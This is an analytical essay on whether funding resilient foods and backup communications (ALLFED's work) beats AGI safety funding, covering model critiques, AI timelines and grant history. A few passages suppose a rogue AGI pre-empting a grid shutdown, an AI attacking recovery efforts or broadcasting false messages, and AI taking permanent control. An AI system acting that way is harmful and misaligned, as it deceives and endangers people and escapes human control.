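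The authors put their own median at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, which they converted to 500 basis points per billion dollars, or 10,000 times Open Philanthropy's figure. This conversion is wrong, because 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times a billion is 20%, or 2,000 basis points, which is 40,000 times Open Philanthropy's figure. They may have mixed up their models, since the published ranges imply medians of roughly 600 basis points for the survey model and 1,500 for Sandberg's.

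The error does not change which side does better, and Open Philanthropy meant its figure to be conservative. The same comparison includes funding thresholds chosen by five individuals, all between 1 and 10 basis points, and food easily meets those too. But this test uses the same disputed inputs for food, so it cannot show whether they are too optimistic.

Bates also criticized the paper for not discounting future costs and benefits, as economists normally do, and thought that doing so could reverse its conclusions. The authors agreed that discounting was important and left it for future work. Discounting distant benefits would shrink the estimated benefits of both programmes, so it might change the ratio between them only modestly. It could have a much larger effect on whether either programme is a better use of money than helping people today.

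The cost estimate drew the sharpest criticism. Bates called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could mitigate some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. The paper's averages are lower, at 20% to 30%, but still remarkable for that price. Bates also objected that the model seems to assume distribution networks survive and that spreading the knowledge costs almost nothing.

Denkenberger and colleagues answered that the sum covers only research and planning before a disaster. They conceded that it was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate. A tenfold increase would reduce the Sandberg model's average ratio from 10 to about 1.

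The logarithmic returns also puzzled Bates. If the money pays for inventing a food, the early dollars achieve nothing until the invention works. The authors replied that research, planning and pilots are separate steps, and that some of the early ones are cheap and raise the odds of success. This is a reasonable defence of funding a first stage, but the survey covered only spending $100 million as a whole, so we can't infer from it how much the first million would achieve.

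Bates described the Sandberg model as another survey with a single respondent, who was also an author and might have known the survey results. Bates suggested that an agricultural economist might have been better placed to estimate some of the inputs. The authors said that Sandberg had not seen the survey model's inputs, but accepted that the same early estimates may influence everyone in such a small field.

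Hanea asked how the modelers knew the model's structure was sound, since they had not tested alternatives. They pointed to the routes to long-term harm they had added since an earlier version, which explains the change without testing it. Denkenberger wrote in 2018 that the ratios had risen about tenfold since the previous year, largely because of those added routes, so the choice of structure can matter as much as any single input.

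Hanea also questioned treating the two risks as independent. The authors agreed that the risks would interact in many ways. A nuclear war might destroy chip factories, for example, or increase the pressure to use autonomous systems. They said modelling this properly was beyond the paper's scope.

Janzwood worried that policymakers would misread a figure such as 84% as a frequency measured in experiments, and suggested pairing it with words such as "high confidence". In its summary of the paper, ALLFED leads with "a confidence of at least 84%" and concludes that resilient foods should be a top priority. The figure is the output of one model, and half of the respondents to the model's survey were affiliated with ALLFED.

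Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI risk to resilient foods on the basis of this paper alone. The authors said that this had never been their aim, and that they had used AGI safety as a benchmark to attract more investment in food. Denkenberger had written in 2018 that he did "not advocate a reduction in AI funding". The cost-effectiveness ratio is still relevant to a donor who can give to only one of the two.

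### Later estimates by other researchers

*Speedrun* (Buhl, 2023) evaluated a narrower project, pilots to test how quickly factories and farms could scale up resilient foods. Buhl's "extremely rough" estimate was $260 million for each 0.01% cut in existential risk, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The central figure comes to about 4 basis points per billion dollars, less than a hundredth of either median for food in the 2022 paper. It is close to the AGI safety median of about 4.5 implied by that paper's published range. Even the optimistic end of Buhl's interval, about 450 basis points per billion dollars, is below both medians for food.

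Pilots cost more than the planning and communication that ALLFED would do first, so the two estimates cover slightly different work. Buhl still thought the project was probably worth doing. The estimate supports funding resilient foods as one longtermist project among several, but not the claim that they are many times better than AGI safety.

CEARCH, a research group that looks for promising charitable causes, examined the benefits to people alive today. It estimated that a $1 million campaign to persuade a few key governments to prepare for global agricultural crises would avert 6,000 deaths in expectation. That is about $170 per death averted, which is within ALLFED's range of $0.20 to $400. By this estimate, the campaign would be about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell.

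In its report, *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter*, CEARCH favoured advocacy over research and pilots, which would suggest spending the money differently from the programme in the 2022 paper. A reply to the report objected that much of its analysis came from research that did not exist before organizations like ALLFED. That is a good argument that the earlier research was valuable, but the next dollar might still do more good if spent persuading governments to use what ALLFED has already learned.

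## AI catastrophes, short timelines and the choices of longtermist funders

The 2022 comparison treats resilient foods and AGI safety as responses to separate risks. A funder who worries mainly about AI would ask whether preparing resilient foods would help in a disaster caused by AI, and whether it would still matter once advanced AI arrives.

### Disasters that AI could cause

Denkenberger (2025) argues in *ALLFED emergency appeal* that resilience remains competitive with AI safety even on short timelines, because AI makes other catastrophes more likely. AI could heighten tensions between nuclear powers and lead to miscalculation. It could also make pandemics easier to engineer and help attackers shut down electricity and industry. JuanGarcia adds engineered crop diseases and the possibility that armed forces already use AI in nuclear weapons systems.

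In these cases AI changes the odds of a disaster but not what survivors need. In ALLFED's median scenario for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia, about 30 million tonnes of soot would cut harvests by roughly 35% and shortages of farm supplies would cut them by about 20%, leaving around half of normal production. The world grows at least twice what people need, so that might be barely enough, but JuanGarcia also expects widespread breakdowns in trade. Food plans would be useful in such a war whether a general or a faulty AI system started it.

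A limited conflict with an AI system could also leave survivors to feed. For example, ALLFED mentions in its research on infrastructure loss that people might deliberately cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AGI. Preparation could help feed people after such a shutdown and might make governments more willing to order it. But they would have to act together, and an AGI dangerous enough to justify the shutdown might well have prepared for it.

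Food resilience can't help if AI kills everyone, and it would do almost nothing for the long-term future if AI takes permanent control, since people could be well fed and still have no say over what happens to them. The case for food resilience as a defence against AI therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from disasters that leave people alive and free to rebuild. Denkenberger and JuanGarcia do not estimate that share in their appeals. A funder who thinks nine-tenths of AI risk is extinction or permanent loss of control would expect food resilience to help with at most the remaining tenth.

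### Preparing to live without electricity

Among AI-related catastrophes, ALLFED has the most developed numbers for attacks on power grids. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared preparation for infrastructure loss with AGI safety. It modelled the loss of nearly all the world's industry and the loss of about a tenth of it. The summary of an earlier version, posted online under the same title, listed a computer virus using narrow AI (AI built for a specific task) among the possible causes.

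The proposed programme is cheap because it would provide backup communications instead of protecting the electrical grid. For roughly $5 million, it would buy ten shortwave radio stations able to transmit across oceans and 4,000 small receivers, all with backup power. Someone with a laptop and a printer could use a receiver to print instructions, and about 80% of the world's people could reach one within a day without motor transport. Protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion, and protecting grids worldwide about $100 billion.

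The first message would tell people that there was a plan and they need not panic. Later ones would explain how to make water safe, build wood-burning stoves and convert cars to be pulled by animals. The rest of the money would pay for testing the instructions with untrained people and planning where city dwellers should move. The authors calculate that farming without industry could still feed everyone, but many people would be far from the food.

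As in the 2022 paper, one version of the model uses Sandberg's estimates. The other combines Denkenberger's estimates with a poll taken after a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference. The poll implied that a global loss of industry would reduce far-future potential by 16% on average, and that about $30 million of preparation would avert 40% of that loss. On average, Sandberg estimated a 7% loss and that $50 million would avert only 3% of it.

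| Spending on preparation | Poll version: ratio to AGI safety | Poll version: confidence that preparation is better | Sandberg's version: ratio to AGI safety | Sandberg's version: confidence that preparation is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last dollar of the programme | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |
| Average over the programme | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Next dollar in 2021 | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |

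The authors are 50% to 88% confident that the last dollar of about $40 million spent this way would do more good than a dollar spent on AGI safety, and they are more confident about the average dollar. But on Sandberg's inputs, the mean benefit of a dollar spent on AGI safety is five times that of the average dollar of preparation and 20 times that of the last. AGI safety can have the higher mean and still do less good in most draws because, as in the 2022 model, a few extreme draws raise its mean. A funder who wants to do the most good in expectation should go by the mean, and on Sandberg's inputs would start the programme but not pay for all of it.

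The two versions' estimates of the value of the average dollar differ by a factor of 500. The largest cause is the assumed probability that the preparations would work, which is 40% in one version and 3% in the other. Sandberg gave more weight to scenarios in which communications fail. Trials of the radios and printed instructions could narrow the gap between these probabilities, and would cost far less than the whole programme.

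The study puts the chance of an extreme solar flare at about 0.1% a year, close to Sandberg's 0.09% for a global loss of industry from any cause. ALLFED has since found that solar storms are very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, so more of the risk would have to come from pandemics and deliberate attacks. AI might well increase both, but radio instructions would be much less useful if an AI system kept attacking during the recovery or broadcast false messages of its own.

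Denkenberger and colleagues wrote in their online summary that AGI safety was more important than resilience and should receive more money in total, and Denkenberger repeated this in 2025. Their argument for resilience is about the value of the next dollar spent on it, which looked so high in 2021 partly because people had spent less than $100,000 on preparing for infrastructure loss.

### How long the preparations would matter

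The 2022 paper says that food preparations would stop being useful once AGI arrived, yet its average horizons are 20 years in the survey model and 75 in the Sandberg model. The preparations would lose their use because a well-controlled AGI could probably prevent a famine or invent better ways to produce food, while an uncontrolled one might kill everyone.

Recent forecasts make both horizons look long. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

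Suppose, then, that food preparations stay useful for only three years and nothing else in the model changes. Each ratio in the survey model shrinks to 3/20 of its old value, and each ratio in the Sandberg model to 3/75:

| Spending on resilient foods | Survey model: 20 years | Survey model: 3 years | Sandberg model: 75 years | Sandberg model: 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.16 |
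| Average over the programme | 20 | 3 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Next dollar in 2022 | 400 | 60 | 100 | 4 |

In both models, the next dollar is still more cost-effective when spent on food than on AGI safety, but the case for the whole programme now depends on which model's inputs the funder accepts. For the average dollar to match AGI safety, the preparations must last one year in the survey model and seven and a half years in the Sandberg model.

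Three years is only an illustration. Preparations could remain useful for some time after AGI arrives, since new food factories take time to build and governments armed with AI could still fight a nuclear war. But preparation also takes time. JuanGarcia estimates that a field trial of crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions would cost $200,000 to $600,000 and take one to two years. A two-year trial would leave one year to use the results. Written plans and lists of emergency contacts would be ready sooner, so short timelines favour them over pilots.

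Short timelines would also affect the AGI safety side of the comparison. That estimate assumes that researchers work whole careers and draw others into the field, and there may be no time for either. If new researchers could contribute little before AGI arrived, the ratios would fall by less than the table shows. But work that can influence the next few AI systems might become more valuable, and the ratios would then fall by more.

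### What else has changed since 2022

The ratios are inversely proportional to the chance of an AI catastrophe, which averages about 5.4% in the 2022 paper. A funder who puts it at 20% should divide them all by 3.7. With a three-year horizon as well, the next-dollar ratios fall to about 16 and 1, and the average ratios to about 0.8 and 0.1. A high AI risk also makes surviving a nuclear winter slightly less valuable for the long-term future, because AI might destroy what the survivors rebuilt.

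A higher risk of nuclear war would instead strengthen the case for resilient foods. JuanGarcia argues that competition over AI and wider geopolitical shifts may be raising that risk. Almost all the value of resilient foods in the Sandberg model comes from nuclear war, so the break-even risk is easy to calculate. With a three-year horizon, the average dollar spent on resilient foods would match one spent on AGI safety if the chance of war were 1.25% a year instead of 0.5%. That is high but within the survey model's range. For a funder who also puts AI risk at 20%, the chance of war would need to be about 4.6% a year, which is much harder to defend.

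AI safety receives far more money than it did when the 2022 paper put spending at $10 million a year. One funder alone now gives nearly three times that. The next dollar for AI safety should therefore be less valuable, as the best opportunities are funded first. This does little to strengthen the case for funding food, though, because the paper had already compared food with AGI safety after $3 billion of spending.

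### What funders have done

The largest grant for resilient foods from a longtermist funder went to Penn State University. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $109,063 for Charles Anderson's team there to draft a research proposal. It described this grant as part of its scientific research work and related it to its efforts on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Penn State University — Research on Emergency Food Resilience (Charles Anderson)* (2020) records a follow-up award of $3,064,660 in May 2020 for four years of research on plants that could grow after a catastrophe, emergency food production and the health effects of such foods.

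Open Philanthropy clearly considered the subject worth funding at that time. The grant also weakens the case for further funding, because adding it to the less than $1 million that the 2022 model counts as already spent would cut the next-dollar ratios to a quarter or less of their previous values. With a three-year horizon, they would be at most about 15 and 1.

ALLFED itself has never received a grant from Open Philanthropy. ALLFED told a donor, in a reply below Denkenberger's appeal, that several Open Philanthropy teams had discussed its request and found no fit. It added that Open Philanthropy had never given a direct reason.

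For years, most of ALLFED's money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants mainly on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The total had reached nearly $1.3 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists another $1,159,000. Its support then fell to $113,000 in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and $30,000 in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). An early grant of $40,000 replaced the $30,000.

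The fund had enough money to raise its total recommendations from $19 million in 2024 to $34.3 million in 2025, but ALLFED's share fell from 0.6% to about 0.1%. The evaluators estimate how much good more money would do at each organization, and the process favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about. In 2025 the six evaluators on the main panel recommended nothing for ALLFED, and a separate panel of three recommended the $30,000. This suggests that the main panel saw better uses for the money, but the fund does not publish its reasons for individual grants.

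Denkenberger attributes the cut to a shift in the fund's priorities toward AI safety, and the overall pattern of its 2025 recommendations fits that explanation. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), written by an ALLFED author, estimates that about $29.4 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and $161,000 to other global catastrophic risks. The AI Futures Project received a recommendation of just over $2 million, about 50 times ALLFED's grant.

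ALLFED responded with public appeals. In 2025 Denkenberger asked for $800,000, roughly what the Penn State team had received per year, to avoid cutting half the budget. He said ALLFED's annual needs were less than 1% of what effective altruists gave to AI safety. The appeal did not prevent the cuts. By November JuanGarcia was seeking about $400,000, on top of what ALLFED expected from major funders, to keep the core team and the most important projects going for a year. Individual projects cost much less. A year's research on combined nuclear winter and infrastructure loss would cost $80,000, and continuing student work on running cars on wood gas would cost about $30,000.

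According to JuanGarcia, Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy are the only effective altruist funders of catastrophic risk work that still seem active on nuclear issues. Longview funded an ALLFED project on US policy. EA Funds, a donation platform, lists ALLFED's past supporters as the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes. EA Funds calls ALLFED's approach "reasonably promising" but says it has no further information about cost-effectiveness.

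Independent assessments are similarly restrained. JuanGarcia quotes Nuño Sempere, who reviewed several longtermist organizations around 2021. Sempere disagreed strongly with ALLFED's estimates of its own impact but found the case for an organization in this area "relatively solid". Grilo, who made the slides on nuclear winter for ALLFED, guesses that this kind of work saves lives about as cheaply as GiveWell's top charities, to within a factor of about ten. That would make ALLFED a reasonable choice for a donor who wants to save lives in the near future, though it is a much more modest claim than ALLFED's own estimate for 10% shortfalls.
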